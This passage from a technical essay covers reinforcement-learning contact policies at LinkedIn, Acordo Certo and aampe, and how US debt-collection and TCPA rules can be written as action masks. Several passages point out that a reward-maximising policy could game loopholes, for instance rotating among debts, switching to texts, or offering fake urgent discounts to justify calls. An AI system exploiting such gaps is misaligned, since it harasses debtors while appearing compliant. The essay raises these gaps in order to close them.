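
### The online tests

LinkedIn staff wrote both papers and ran the tests. They gave each new policy to a share of users and compared it with LinkedIn's existing threshold-based system. All the changes with numbers in the table are statistically significant:

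| Change against the existing system | Policy for notifications that can wait | Multi-objective policy without the conservative penalty | Multi-objective policy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | +0.30% | Not significant | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | Not reported | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notification volume | −3.49% | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click-through rate | +4.53% | −7.79% | +2.26% |
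| Users unfollowing notifications | −4.37% | Not reported | Not reported |

Without the conservative penalty, the multi-objective policy sent more notifications and had worse results, even though its reward penalized volume. With the conservative penalty, it brought more visits from fewer notifications, and LinkedIn extended it to all users. The gains in sessions are percentages of all visits to the site, including those unrelated to notifications, so they look small. In a further test, a policy trained on predicted instead of observed visits increased sessions by another 0.35% and cut volume by 1.44%.

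Unfollows are the only direct sign of annoyance in the table. They fell by 4.37% while notification volume fell by 3.49%, so unfollows per notification fell by only about 1%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to lower volume. They also note that they trained and tested within a single week, which is too short to detect annoyance that builds over months.

Offline evaluation cannot replace such tests when a limit matters. The team compared offline estimates with live results for six policies. The estimates tracked the live differences in volume well, with an $r^2$ of 0.94, but were systematically too high. They could help staff choose between two policies, but not confirm that either would stay below a given number of messages.

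### Letting an algorithm set the price

LinkedIn's staff searched for suitable weights. A Lagrangian method adjusts the price automatically to meet a stated limit. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost, here the average number of messages, and $d$ for the limit. For a given price $\lambda$, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

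and then updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$. If the policy sends more messages than the limit allows, the penalty rises and the next policy sends fewer. If the policy sends fewer than the limit allows, the penalty falls, but never below zero.

For example, suppose a company wants an average of two messages a week per customer. For a fifth of customers, who respond readily, the first message in a week is worth just under 1. For the rest it is worth just under 0.5. Each further message in the week is worth 0.1 less than the one before. The policy sends messages until the next one would be worth less than the price. With $\eta = 0.05$ and fractions treated as averages over several weeks, training runs as follows:

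| Round | Price λ | Messages to responsive customers | Messages to the rest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Eventually | 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

After the first round the average is four above the limit, so the penalty rises by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The excess then halves in each round. The average eventually meets the limit, but responsive customers still receive six messages a week. The update uses only the average, and the penalty is the same for everyone, so the method does not react when a particular person receives too many.

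Every round before the end also exceeds the limit, because the penalty weight rises only after a policy has sent too many messages. Larger steps do not solve the problem. With $\eta = 0.2$, the example ends up alternating forever between averages of 2.8 and 1.2. In offline training, no customer receives the excess messages, because $J_c$ is estimated from logs, but the final penalty weight is then only as good as that estimate. A system that keeps adjusting the weight after launch sends the excess messages to real people.

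An average limit may be good enough for message fatigue, which builds up gradually rather than from any single message. A week slightly over the target does little damage. A company that mainly wants to limit its total volume can reasonably use an average, although responsive users may still need a cap of their own.

Withdrawn consent is different because the first message after the withdrawal already breaks the rule. A Lagrangian method could count these messages and set their limit to $d = 0$. The penalty for each message would then rise after every breach and never fall, but a large enough expected payment could still outweigh it. The method also needs breaches, in the log or in live use, to learn how high the penalty must be. Checking the consent record before the policy chooses an action can block these messages without a penalty or any earlier breaches.

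### A two-day rule at Acordo Certo

Acordo Certo lists debts from about 30 partners, including banks, shops and telecoms companies, and contacts debtors by text and email. Melo, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *PulseRL*, trained a policy that decided each day whether to notify each user. The state included the person's age, presumed income and welfare status, the size and age of the debts, and the days since the last payment and the last notification. The reward was

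$$R = \varphi_r 1_r + \varphi_d 1_d - 0.001 - 0.033 \cdot 1_a$$

The first two terms are the customer's predicted lifetime value when she registers on the platform and when she agrees to pay a debt. The constant 0.001 is subtracted at each step, which favours quick results. The last term subtracts 0.033 for a notification. If a registration is worth 1, a notification has to raise the chance of registration by more than 3.3 percentage points to increase the expected reward, unless it also leads to an agreement or helps later.

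The notification system applied the company's business rules after the policy had chosen an action. Melo and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids notifying a user on two consecutive days. This post-decision filter can make the rule a hard constraint if every message passes through it and it has a complete record of past messages.

Researchers at Deep Learning Brazil, with a co-author from Acordo Certo, compared two versions of the conservative policy, one fixed after launch and one retrained daily, with three other methods: imitation of past decisions, a standard deep Q-network, and PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. They pre-trained the deep Q-network and PPO by imitation because starting with random messages would have cost too much. Each model began with about 8,000 users, but the researchers later gave the conservative models 20,000 because they proved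 cheaper to run.

The fixed conservative policy had higher rates of registrations and agreements per notification than all three baselines throughout the test. The retrained version finished with the best registration rate but did no better than the baselines on agreements. Melo and colleagues suspect that agreements were too rare for the policy to learn from them through daily retraining. They present the online results as charts, without margins of error.

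Measuring success per notification also favours a policy that sends few. For example, a policy that gets 50 registrations from 1,000 notifications has a rate of 5%. One that sends 400 to the users most likely to register and gets 30 has a rate of 7.5%, although it brings in fewer people. The fixed conservative policy sent notifications less often than the imitation policy. The comparison also had no group without notifications, so it counted people who would have registered anyway. It supports the claim that the conservative policy used messages more selectively, but it doesn't show how many extra debts people settled because of them.

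### A payment credited to a message nobody sent

Suppose a customer receives a message on Monday. On Tuesday the policy chooses "send" again, but the filter blocks the message, and the customer pays that afternoon. If the log records the policy's choice instead of what was sent, training credits the payment to Tuesday's blocked message, although the customer may have paid because of Monday's message or because her wages arrived.

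The size of the error depends on what else the log contains. Take 200 customers who are otherwise alike:

| Message on Monday | Policy's choice on Tuesday | Result of the filter | Customers | Customers who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Send | Message sent | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| Yes | Send | Message blocked | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| No | Hold | Nothing to block | 100 | 8 (8%) |

If the log records choices and the state leaves out Monday's message, the payment rate is 14% for "send" and 8% for "hold", so a message seems to add 6 percentage points. The correct comparison includes only customers who could have received a message on Tuesday. Of those, 10% paid after a message and 8% without one, so a message adds 2 points. If a message costs as much as 4 points are worth, the faulty log leads the policy to send messages that lose money.

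The first repair is to log the executed action, meaning what the customer actually received. This works only if the state also includes the history that the rule depends on. Otherwise, the 40 customers whose messages were blocked are counted in the "hold" group, and its payment rate becomes 16 in 140, or 11.4%. Sending a message would then appear to reduce payments, because the "hold" group includes people still responding to Monday's message.

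The system must also update the history from the actions it actually executed. If it records Tuesday's blocked message as sent, the two-day rule will also block Wednesday's message, and a policy that chooses "send" every day may never reach that customer again.

The other fix is to give the policy the mask, so that it cannot choose "send" on Tuesday and its choice is always the action executed. Training must also use the mask, taking the maximum in the learning target over permitted actions only. Suppose that on the day after a message, training values "hold" at 3 and a forbidden "send" at 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an unmasked maximum adds 4.5 to the value of Monday's message, while the correct addition is 2.7. The policy would overvalue Monday's message by counting the value of a forbidden message on Tuesday. Standard tools can handle such restrictions; for instance, the reinforcement-learning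 library described in *Pearl* (2023) allows different sets of actions in different states.

Logging the policy's choices does not always cause an error. If the state includes Monday's message, and the policy's choices on Tuesday do not depend on hidden signs that someone will pay, the policy will correctly learn that choosing "send" or "hold" on a blocked day makes no difference to payments. The error returns if the company relaxes the two-day rule, because the old log then appears to contain evidence about second-day messages that nobody received.

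It is unclear whether PulseRL had this fault. Melo and colleagues write that the models stored their decisions in the company's database, which suggests a log of choices, but their success rates count notifications "executed by the agent", which suggests a record of messages sent. They do not specify which they used for training, and the instructions in *Code for PulseRL* do not settle it. Even if the training data recorded choices, the damage would have been limited because the state included the days since the last notification and because they treated the business rules as part of the environment that the policy learns about.

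LinkedIn's design allows the opposite error. In the system that Yuan and colleagues describe, separate software decides whether to send or drop a notification that is about to expire, so a user may receive a notification that the policy chose to hold. If the log records only the policy's choice, a visit prompted by that notification counts in favour of holding it.

### Deployments since 2025

LinkedIn has since developed a different kind of policy. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that conservative Q-learning was unstable in training, sensitive to its settings and hard to reproduce. The replacement model learns to predict the logged action from the user's recent history and the rewards that followed the action. In use, LinkedIn staff set a target reward at the high end of the range the model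 predicts for that user, and the model predicts the action that goes with it. In an online comparison by LinkedIn staff, the new policy produced 0.72% more sessions than a conservative Q-learning policy.

The model keeps visits, clicks and volume as separate rewards, so staff can change the balance without retraining. The volume penalty adapts to circumstances, but it remains a soft constraint. For each notification, the model also receives a list of eligible actions, which may include a push notification, a mark on the app's icon, or no message. Using this list as an input makes ineligible choices less likely, but the neural network can still give an ineligible action the highest score. To guarantee compliance, the system has to remove ineligible actions after scoring and before the final choice.

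Its memory also limits the rules it can apply. The system stores up to 16 past decisions per user and periodically deletes records older than 14 days, so a rule that withholds an offer for 60 days would need a separate counter.

*Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses the timing, frequency, channel and content of marketing messages. Abboud, Hanna and their colleagues all worked for aampe, the company that sells the system. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible effects for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. Options with little evidence have wide ranges, so the system sometimes picks them and learns more about them. Unlike offline training, this method experiments constantly on live users.

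Marketing staff maintain a catalogue of messages. The system picks a tone, an offer, a greeting and other elements separately, then sends the closest match among the messages the user is eligible for. This stops the system from inventing a threat or a false promise, but it does not limit how often the company contacts someone. It also creates a version of the credit problem. If the system picks a friendly tone and a discount, but the closest eligible message has no discount, the outcome should be credited to the message the user received. Abboud and colleagues do not specify whether the system credits that message or the elements it originally picked.

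The three-week test covered 6.4 million users of a ride-hailing and food delivery app. Although the system is designed to cover email, texts and WhatsApp, the test used only push notifications and in-app messages. Across four features, the 99% confidence intervals for the rise in the share of users who completed the target action ran from 0.07 to 0.48 percentage points. But the system's push notifications were sent in addition to the usual ones, which both groups received, so some of the gain may come from sending more messages rather than better ones. LinkedIn's results don't have this ambiguity because its successful policies sent fewer notifications than the systems they replaced.

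A longer trial by the same company lasted eleven months and covered 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, compared the learned system with a 10% holdout group that received the app's usual messages. Marketers kept improving the catalogue and strategy for the first four months, then left the system to continue learning without them for the last seven.

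In the first phase, days on which users opened the app directly from a notification rose by 65.3%, while days with a purchase or similar conversion rose by 0.3%, with a margin of error of 0.24 points. In the second phase, conversion days rose by 0.2%, with a margin of 0.27 points, so the true change could have been zero. The advantage over the holdout group was also shrinking by the end of the trial. Jeunen and colleagues conclude that the system can sustain its gains for months without staff, but the evidence for this is much stronger for notification opens than for conversions.

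Related systems handle other parts of sales and debt collection. *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025), which shares an author with PulseRL, describes a deployed system that sets discounts on debts at a large financial institution, and reports higher collections with lower average discounts. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks sales leads for human staff. In a 160-day test in two provinces, it reports 4.7% more conversions in one and 8.7% more in the other. Such a ranking can determine whom staff call first, so the contact rules must still be applied to their call list.

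The papers on aampe's three-week and eleven-month trials do not report how many people unsubscribed or turned notifications off. A system can raise opens by 65% while driving a small share of users away for good, and those users may matter most when a company judges whether its limits are tight enough. Companies can measure these losses at scale. LinkedIn counted unfollows in its test of non-urgent notifications, and *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2026), a separate paper by Jeunen and Wheeler, reports about 21% less unsubscribing than under the usual messages.

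## United States limits on collection calls and texts, written as constraints

LinkedIn and Acordo Certo chose their own limits on messages and could loosen them. Debt collectors in the United States must also follow federal rules on when they may make contact, how often they may phone, and what they must do when someone asks them to stop. Most of these rules depend on a date, a count or a yes-or-no fact, so a collector can write them as an action mask. Supplying the facts for the mask is harder, because the collector must track calls over a rolling week and doesn't always know where a customer is.

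### The rules in December 2026

The main rule for debt collectors is Regulation F, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (CFPB, 2020). It took effect on 30 November 2021 and mainly covers firms that collect debts owed to someone else, so it usually doesn't apply to a bank that phones its own borrowers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) still contains the limits on calls, and the government's online edition still had the rules on contact times and opt-outs in July 2026 (eCFR, *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection*).

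The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) applies to businesses generally, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules under it. eCFR's *§ 64.1200 Delivery restrictions* requires callers to get consent before using an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a mobile phone. In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed "automatic dialling system" to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. A text to a debtor whom the collector picked from its own records therefore often needs no consent under this rule, but a call from an AI voice agent does. The same section bans sales calls to homes before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the recipient's local time. A payment reminder is not normally a sales call, so Regulation F sets a collector's permitted hours.

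Under the rules that FCC (2024) adopted, people can withdraw their consent in any reasonable way, and the caller must comply within a reasonable time, and no later than ten business days. Manatt's *FCC Delays “Revoke All” Provision of New Revocation Rules* lists both requirements among those that the FCC did not delay.

The FCC did delay one part of the rule, known as "revoke all", which would require a caller to treat an opt-out from one type of message as an opt-out from all its automated calls and texts, including those on unrelated matters. An order of 6 January 2026 postponed this part for the second time, to 31 January 2027 (*FCC Extends Limited Waiver for Part of the TCPA Consent Revocation Rule*, 2026). The FCC was also considering whether to change or drop the requirement (Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, *FCC Extends Compliance Deadline for “Revoke All” Rule*, 2026), and it wanted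 to avoid "potentially unnecessary compliance costs" (Rubin, *FCC Further Extends Effective Date of the TCPA's Consent Revocation Rule*, 2026). Unless a later order changes the date, callers have eight weeks left to prepare.

McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson (2025) made the TCPA harder to encode. In that case, a dispute over unwanted faxes, the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private TCPA suits are not bound by the FCC's interpretation of the Act. They must interpret the statute themselves, with appropriate respect for the agency's view. For example, the FCC treats a text message as a call, but a judge may now disagree. The decision did not repeal any FCC rule, and it is less clear how far it weakens rules that Congress told the agency to write. A company that contacts people nationwide can avoid much of the uncertainty by encoding the stricter reading wherever the FCC and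 a court might differ, though this will also block some lawful messages.

### Permitted hours when the location is uncertain

Under CFPB's *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection*, a collector must assume that any time before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. at the customer's location is inconvenient, unless it knows otherwise. The rule covers emails and texts as well as calls, and it applies to the time the collector sends a message, not the time the customer reads it. If the mask permits a text at 8:55 p.m. but the text waits in a queue until 9:05 p.m., the collector has broken the rule. The system must therefore repeat the check just before sending.

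Suppose a customer's mobile number has an area code in the Eastern time zone and her home address is in the Pacific zone. The collector complies if it uses only the hours that are permitted in both places. The day starts at 8:00 Pacific time, which is 11:00 Eastern, and ends at 21:00 Eastern. The collector has ten hours instead of thirteen. In code, the mask checks every zone where the customer might be:

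```
hours_ok(customer, now):
    for each zone in possible_zones(customer):
        if local_time(now, zone) is before 08:00 or after 21:00:
            return NO
    if now is a time the customer has called inconvenient:
        return NO
    return YES
```

If the collector has no information about a customer's location, `possible_zones` should return every American zone where the customer might live. An empty list would skip the loop and permit contact at any hour. Returning every zone makes the check fail closed, meaning that a missing fact leads to the stricter treatment. With Hawaii as the westernmost zone on the list, the collector has eight permitted hours a day in winter, from 13:00 to 21:00 Eastern time. In summer it has seven, starting at 14:00, because Hawaii does not change its clocks.

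In its local-time mode, Adobe's marketing software does not enforce quiet hours for profiles without a time zone. Twilio, which sends texts and calls for other companies, infers location from the area code by default. A woman who kept her New York number after moving to California could therefore get a text at 8:00 a.m. Eastern time, which is 5:00 a.m. where she lives. A collector with her California address on file could not use the area code as a defense.

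The data for the last check in the code is harder to get. If a customer says she is free on weekdays except from 3 to 5 p.m., and never on weekends, the collector must respect those times until she changes them, even if she doesn't use the word "inconvenient". In one of CFPB's examples, the creditor's file contains a note that the customer cannot be disturbed on Tuesdays and Thursdays until the end of the year, and the collector is expected to know this. A person or program has to turn such notes into blocked hours before the mask can use them.

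Some facts also restrict contact at any hour. If the collector knows that a lawyer represents the customer on the debt, it must normally deal with the lawyer. If it has reason to know that the customer's employer forbids such calls, it may not contact her at work. Both facts can be recorded as yes-or-no entries, although they, too, often start as remarks in a phone call.

### Seven calls in any seven days

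A collector stays within the call limit in CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* by phoning a person about a particular debt no more than seven times within seven consecutive days, and by waiting seven days after a conversation about that debt before phoning about it again.

To enforce this limit, the mask must count the calls made on the day of each proposed call and the six days before it, and block the proposed call if it would be the eighth. A counter that resets every Monday would allow seven calls on Sunday and seven more on Monday. The mask does not need to check later seven-day periods separately, because it would already have blocked the last call in any period that exceeded the limit.

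The system can store seven counts for each debt, one for each day in the window, and the mask only has to add them up. At midnight, every count moves back a day and the oldest drops out. If the counts add up to at most seven, there are 3,432 possible histories, compared with eight possible values for a plain counter. A customer with three debts has about 40 billion possible combinations, which is too many to learn a value for each in a lookup table, but a neural network can take the 21 daily counts as inputs.

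Most published methods for adding history to the state use a total that never falls. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a running total that grows until the training episode ends. Old calls therefore never expire if an episode lasts as long as the debt, and the Monday problem returns if it lasts a week. The paper's deep Q-learning version also ignores the limit when it picks an action and relies on penalties to discourage breaches, so a collector would still need the mask.

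The mask should also count days by the date at the customer's location. If a collector phones a customer in New York once on Wednesday 1 April and six more times by the afternoon of Tuesday 7 April, an eighth call that evening would exceed the limit. But at 20:30 in New York it is already 8 April in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard clock on many servers. A mask that uses UTC dates will drop the 1 April call from its window and permit the eighth call.

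The next task is to decide which events to count. The official interpretation settles most cases:

| Event | Does it count towards the seven calls? |
|---|---|
| The phone rings and nobody answers | Yes |
| The call reaches voicemail, even if the phone never rings | Yes |
| The collector places a message directly in the voicemail box | Yes |
| The line is busy or the number is out of service | No |
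| The customer agreed to the call within the past seven days | No, unless her consent has ended |
| The number turns out to belong to someone else | No, once the collector learns this |
| The collector sends a text or an email | No |

The collector learns some of these facts only after dialling. If two dialling systems each see that one call is left, both may use it, so the software should reserve a place in the count before dialling and release it if the line is busy. If the number turns out to be wrong, the software has to remove earlier days' calls to it from the count. The system therefore needs a log of individual calls and the numbers dialled, as well as a daily total.

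FDIC's *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* explains that an unanswered call is still an attempt to communicate, so the rules on hours and stop requests apply to it. The busy call in the table is exempt only from the count, so the rule on hours still applies if a collector calls at midnight and gets a busy signal.

### The pause after a conversation

The day of a conversation is the first day of the pause. If a customer and a collector speak on Thursday 13 August, the collector may phone again on Thursday 20 August. A customer who calls to ask about the debt also starts the pause, so incoming calls must update the same record as outgoing ones.

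The consumer can lift the limits by agreeing to further calls. If she answers on Friday and asks the collector to "call back on Monday", it may do so. This consent lasts at most seven days, counting the day she gives it. It ends sooner if she set a shorter period, changes her mind, or has another conversation about the debt. She must give it directly to this collector, so consent in the original lender's files does not count.

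The mask for calls about one debt then looks like this:

```
call_ok(debt, today):
    if callback_consent(debt) is valid today:
        return YES
    if days from last_conversation(debt) to today < 7:
        return NO
    if calls counted from (today - 6) to today >= 7:
        return NO
    return YES
```

The order of the lines matters because valid consent must override both limits. Consent does not override the rules on hours or a request to stop phoning, so the full mask must also require `hours_ok` and the consent checks below to pass.

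This code gives an odd result for one of the CFPB's examples. A customer emails on Thursday 4 June that the collector can phone her about repayment options. The collector makes eight unanswered calls between Monday 8 June and Wednesday 10 June, and none of them counts. Her consent lapses on Thursday 11 June. Because the window then contains no counted calls, the code would permit seven more that day, making fifteen in four days. All fifteen would pass the numerical test, but a court could still find the pattern harassing.

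### Consent and its withdrawal

Three kinds of request can close a channel. A customer may withdraw consent under the TCPA. She may ask a collector not to use a particular medium, for example by saying "stop calling". She may also write that she refuses to pay or wants no more contact, which ends nearly all communication about that debt. The code can treat them together:

```
consent_ok(customer, channel, debt, topic):
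    if customer has asked for no contact about this debt: return NO
    if customer has asked us not to use this channel:     return NO
    if this channel needs consent and
       there is no valid consent for this topic:          return NO
    return YES
```

The FCC's rule allows a maximum of ten business days to process a withdrawal. For a text received on Friday 18 December 2026, the tenth business day is 5 January, eighteen calendar days later, because weekends, Christmas Day and New Year's Day don't count. But a company that can update its records in a minute may struggle to show that eighteen days was reasonable.

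Regulation F has no such allowance. A written request to end contact takes effect when the collector receives it. In CFPB's example, a customer posts a letter on 3 August and it arrives on 6 August, so an email sent on 4 August is lawful. An email sent on 7 August would be unlawful, even if nobody had opened the letter yet. A collector should therefore block the channel on receipt and focus on shortening the time between when a request arrives and when it is entered in the database.

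Another reason to keep the ten days out of the mask is that much of the downside of an extra text is the risk that the customer will opt out, and that risk is gone once she has. A policy that observes a pending withdrawal and may still text for ten days would have an incentive to send as many texts as it could in that time.

A company may send one text to confirm an opt-out. A fixed rule can handle this message, since the policy has nothing to decide. Regulation F also requires every collection email and text to include a simple way to opt out. The easiest way to encode this requirement is to put the notice in every template the policy can use.

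The "revoke all" requirement would change the last check. Today a company can store consent separately for each topic, so an opt-out from payment reminders does not stop fraud alerts. Under the requirement, one opt-out would set every topic to no, except for messages that need no consent, an exception set out in an earlier FCC order. Because the requirement's date has moved twice, the scope of an opt-out should be a setting with a start date, which staff can change without rewriting the mask.

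### Learning under the mask

A mask makes each contact lawful, but the policy also has to learn that making a call now can rule out a better one later. Suppose a customer has one call left in her window and no more will become available before the day after tomorrow. A call now has a 10% chance of bringing in $100, and a call tomorrow evening has a 15% chance. The expected value is $10 for calling now and $15 for waiting, so the policy should wait.

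For a customer with plenty of calls left, the policy should call now and try again tomorrow if she hasn't paid. Ignoring the pause that a conversation would start, the two calls together are worth $10 + 0.9 × $15 = $23.50. If the state leaves out the call history, the policy must treat these two customers alike. It will either waste the first customer's last call or miss a chance to call the second.

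Adding the history is not enough. As with Acordo Certo's two-day rule, the maximum in the learning target must cover only permitted actions:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in M(s')} Q(s',a')$$

where $M(s')$ is the set of actions the mask permits in the next state. If the maximum runs over all actions, training will assume that the customer with one call left can be phoned today and again tomorrow. It values today's call at $23.50 and waiting at $15. The policy calls now, the mask blocks tomorrow's call, and the collector ends up with an expected $10. With the restricted maximum, today's call is worth $10 and the policy waits.

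Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, uses the same restricted update for a simulated aircraft, to stop the value of impossible manoeuvres from spreading to earlier states. Unlike the aircraft's physical limits, a collector's limits change with the law, so its engineers have to recompute the mask for every next state in an old log, using the current rules. A log from before November 2021 may include customers who received fifteen calls in a week, and what happened next in those cases is poor evidence about customers who receive three.

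The hospital-discharge design in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* separates legal checks from learning. A supervisory layer enforces TCPA contact limits, permitted hours and consent immediately before an action reaches the patient. Training also restricts the maximum to available actions, but the paper defines availability by whether staff and systems are likely enough to carry out the action, not by whether it is legal.

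If the legal limits exist only in the supervisory layer, patients are protected, but the policy may still make plans that depend on contacts the layer will block. The designers could prevent this by marking every unlawful action as unavailable during training. They have not yet built the full outreach system, and their simulations of treatment for high blood pressure and diabetes did not test the supervisory layer.

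The frequency limits in such a system would differ from a collector's. The FCC lets healthcare providers send certain automated messages to mobile phones without consent, up to one a day and three a week. Unlike Regulation F, this exemption does not refer to consecutive days, so a sliding window is the safer way to encode the weekly limit because it also satisfies a limit on calendar weeks.

A policy can stay within the limits a mask enforces and still use its allowance badly. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) studied simulated mobile networks in which each base station had an energy budget and each user could switch stations only a limited number of times. A run-time mask enforced the budgets for every policy compared. The policies spread the budgets over time differently, depending on their learned penalties for using them, and one type was slow to start saving when budgets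 were tight. Similarly, a collections policy could use all seven calls by Tuesday and have none left on payday.

If a language model chooses the contacts, a list of permitted actions in its instructions, like the one LinkedIn's newer model receives, is only a soft constraint. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave chess-playing models a list of allowed moves and penalized any answer outside it, but a model could still produce a forbidden move. A contact system therefore needs separate software that rejects any action not on the list.

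Training with the mask also teaches the policy the cost of an opt-out without a separate penalty, because the states that follow an opt-out permit fewer actions and are worth less. Suppose a text has a 2% chance of causing an opt-out. If the opt-out would end only payment reminders, worth $10 in future collections, the expected cost is $0.20. If it would end all automated messages, worth $40, the expected cost is $0.80. "Revoke all" would therefore make some texts unprofitable that are worth sending today, and the company would have to retrain the policy to stop it sending them, as with New York's warrants.

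### Dead ends

A policy can have no lawful action left when one rule requires a contact that another prohibits. For example, some mortgage servicers must phone borrowers about ways to avoid losing their homes. If Regulation F also covers such a servicer, the servicer can reach the regulation's call limit before making the required call.

Suppose the required call is due on Friday. The servicer made no calls last week and two a day on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so on Thursday it has one call left. If the policy uses that call for a payment reminder, the servicer cannot call again until Monday, after the required call is due. The reminder is within the limit, but it leads to a dead end, a state from which the servicer cannot meet all its duties.

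Rastgoftar removes dead ends before training by working backwards. In the servicer's case, the first step is to delete the state "Friday, seven calls made, required call outstanding", since no permitted action there meets the deadline. The next step is to forbid any action that leads to it, which rules out Thursday's reminder. If this leaves some other state with no acceptable action, that state goes too, and the process repeats until nothing changes. In symbols, the safe set $F$ is the largest set of states in which at least one action keeps the system inside $F$, and the final mask permits only

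$$M(s)=\{a \in A(s) : \text{every possible next state } s' \text{ is in } F\}$$

where $A(s)$ contains the actions that the immediate rules allow. Rastgoftar's flight simulation started with about ten thousand states and twenty actions, which is small enough for this calculation. A single debt with 3,432 call histories and a deadline a few days away is of similar size.

His aircraft model predicts one next state for each action, but a phone call can end in several ways. Even if the servicer has made only three calls, a reminder on Thursday may lead to a conversation about the debt and start the seven-day pause. The backward calculation must allow for this outcome, however unlikely, so strictly applied it would forbid all reminders from the previous Saturday onwards. The servicer can avoid losing the week by having its staff give the required information in any conversation.

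No calculation can prevent the customer from blocking the required call, either by phoning on Wednesday, which starts the pause, or by asking the servicer to stop calling. Regulation F lets a collector use a medium that the customer has refused if another law requires the communication, and the CFPB lists compliance with other laws among the reasons that can excuse a call above the limit. The required call should therefore be a separate action with its own conditions, and a member of staff should approve any use of these exceptions. If the exceptions were also available for ordinary reminders, the policy would learn to use them for those too.

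### What the call limit leaves out

A collector that stays within the seven-call limit is presumed to comply with the ban on repeated calls intended to annoy, abuse or harass, and one that exceeds it is presumed to break the ban. Evidence can overturn either presumption, which a mask cannot represent because it only allows or blocks each call.

Some lawful calls will therefore be blocked. If a conversation about a settlement cuts out, the collector may be justified in calling back at once. If it learns on Monday that a customer's payment failed and that the creditor will add a late fee after Tuesday, a warning call may be excusable even during the pause. The collector cannot create the urgency itself, though. The CFPB does not accept a "one-time only" discount that supposedly expires the next day as a reason to call when the collector could have offered it all month. Otherwise, a policy that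 controls both discounts and calls, as in Prado and colleagues' simulator, could offer a short-lived discount to justify a call.

The larger risk is that the mask permits illegal calls. Making seven calls in one day is within the limit but can overturn the presumption of compliance. So can making two unanswered calls within five minutes, or calling someone who has already said that she does not owe the money. A collector can add a minimum gap between calls and a daily cap to the mask. A cap of one call a day about each debt also prevents more than seven calls in seven days.

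The limit also applies to each debt separately. A collector collecting a medical debt and two credit card debts from the same person may count each unanswered call towards any one of them, so it can make 21 unanswered calls in seven days, three a day, and still be presumed to comply. Student loans that were serviced under a single account number count as one debt, but most other debts are not combined.

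The pause has the same gap. If the collector and the customer discuss only the medical debt on Monday, the pause does not cover the credit cards, so the collector can phone about one card on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday. A policy that earns a reward for each payment and can choose which debt to raise may find this sequence from the mask alone, without anyone programming it.

Texts and emails don't count toward the seven-call limit, so a policy that has used its seven calls will turn to these channels if they bring in any money. The CFPB gives the example of a collector that makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several unsolicited emails. The calls comply with the limit and the emails might be acceptable alone, but together they are likely to amount to harassment. Numerous unsolicited texts every day for several days are likely to be harassment even without a call. The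 CFPB's interpretation doesn't set a numeric limit for either case.

A collector can close most of these gaps with one cap per person across all debts and channels:

```
total_ok(person, today):
    contacts = calls + texts + emails from (today - 6) to today
    return YES if contacts < company_limit, otherwise NO
```

The code is simple, but Regulation F does not set the value of `company_limit`, so the collector has to choose it. The same number may be reasonable for someone who has ignored two letters and oppressive for someone who has explained that she lost her job. Duties against unfair and abusive conduct raise the same difficulty more broadly.

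## Checking that the rules hold: proofs, run-time enforcement and the Commonwealth Bank penalties

A collector that has written its seven-call limit as an action mask will want to tell regulators that its contact policy never breaks the rule. That statement combines four claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

| Claim | Example of a failure | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal rule matches the law | The software accepts an unsubscribe page behind a log-in, which the law forbids | Lawyers working with engineers |
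| The data are true | A customer unsubscribed, but the database still lists her as consenting | Tests that compare the records with what customers did |
| Every message passes the check | A branch sends its own newsletter from a separate mailing tool | Engineers, with some help from proofs |
| Nothing relevant changes between the check and dispatch | The system checks a mailing list at 2 a.m., a customer opts out at 5 a.m., and her email leaves at 6 a.m. | A proof, if it takes the delay into account |

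A proof can establish that a program follows a formal rule for every possible input. Lawyers and courts still have to decide whether that rule interprets the statute correctly. The proof also takes database entries as given, so it cannot show that they are true.

Engineers can make it feasible to prove full coverage and timing by simplifying the system. If only one component holds the passwords for the company's email and text providers, no other program can send messages through them. The company can then compare the providers' delivery records with the component's approvals. If a provider delivered 1,000,400 texts and the component approved 1,000,000, 400 texts bypassed the component. The same component can check each message immediately before sending it and handle each customer's requests and messages one at a time, so that an opt-out cannot take effect between the check and the sending.

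### Verifying the mask instead of the network

A neural network has too many possible inputs to test them all. New York's tax policy used about 200 features, and even if each could only be yes or no, there would be about 10^60 combinations.

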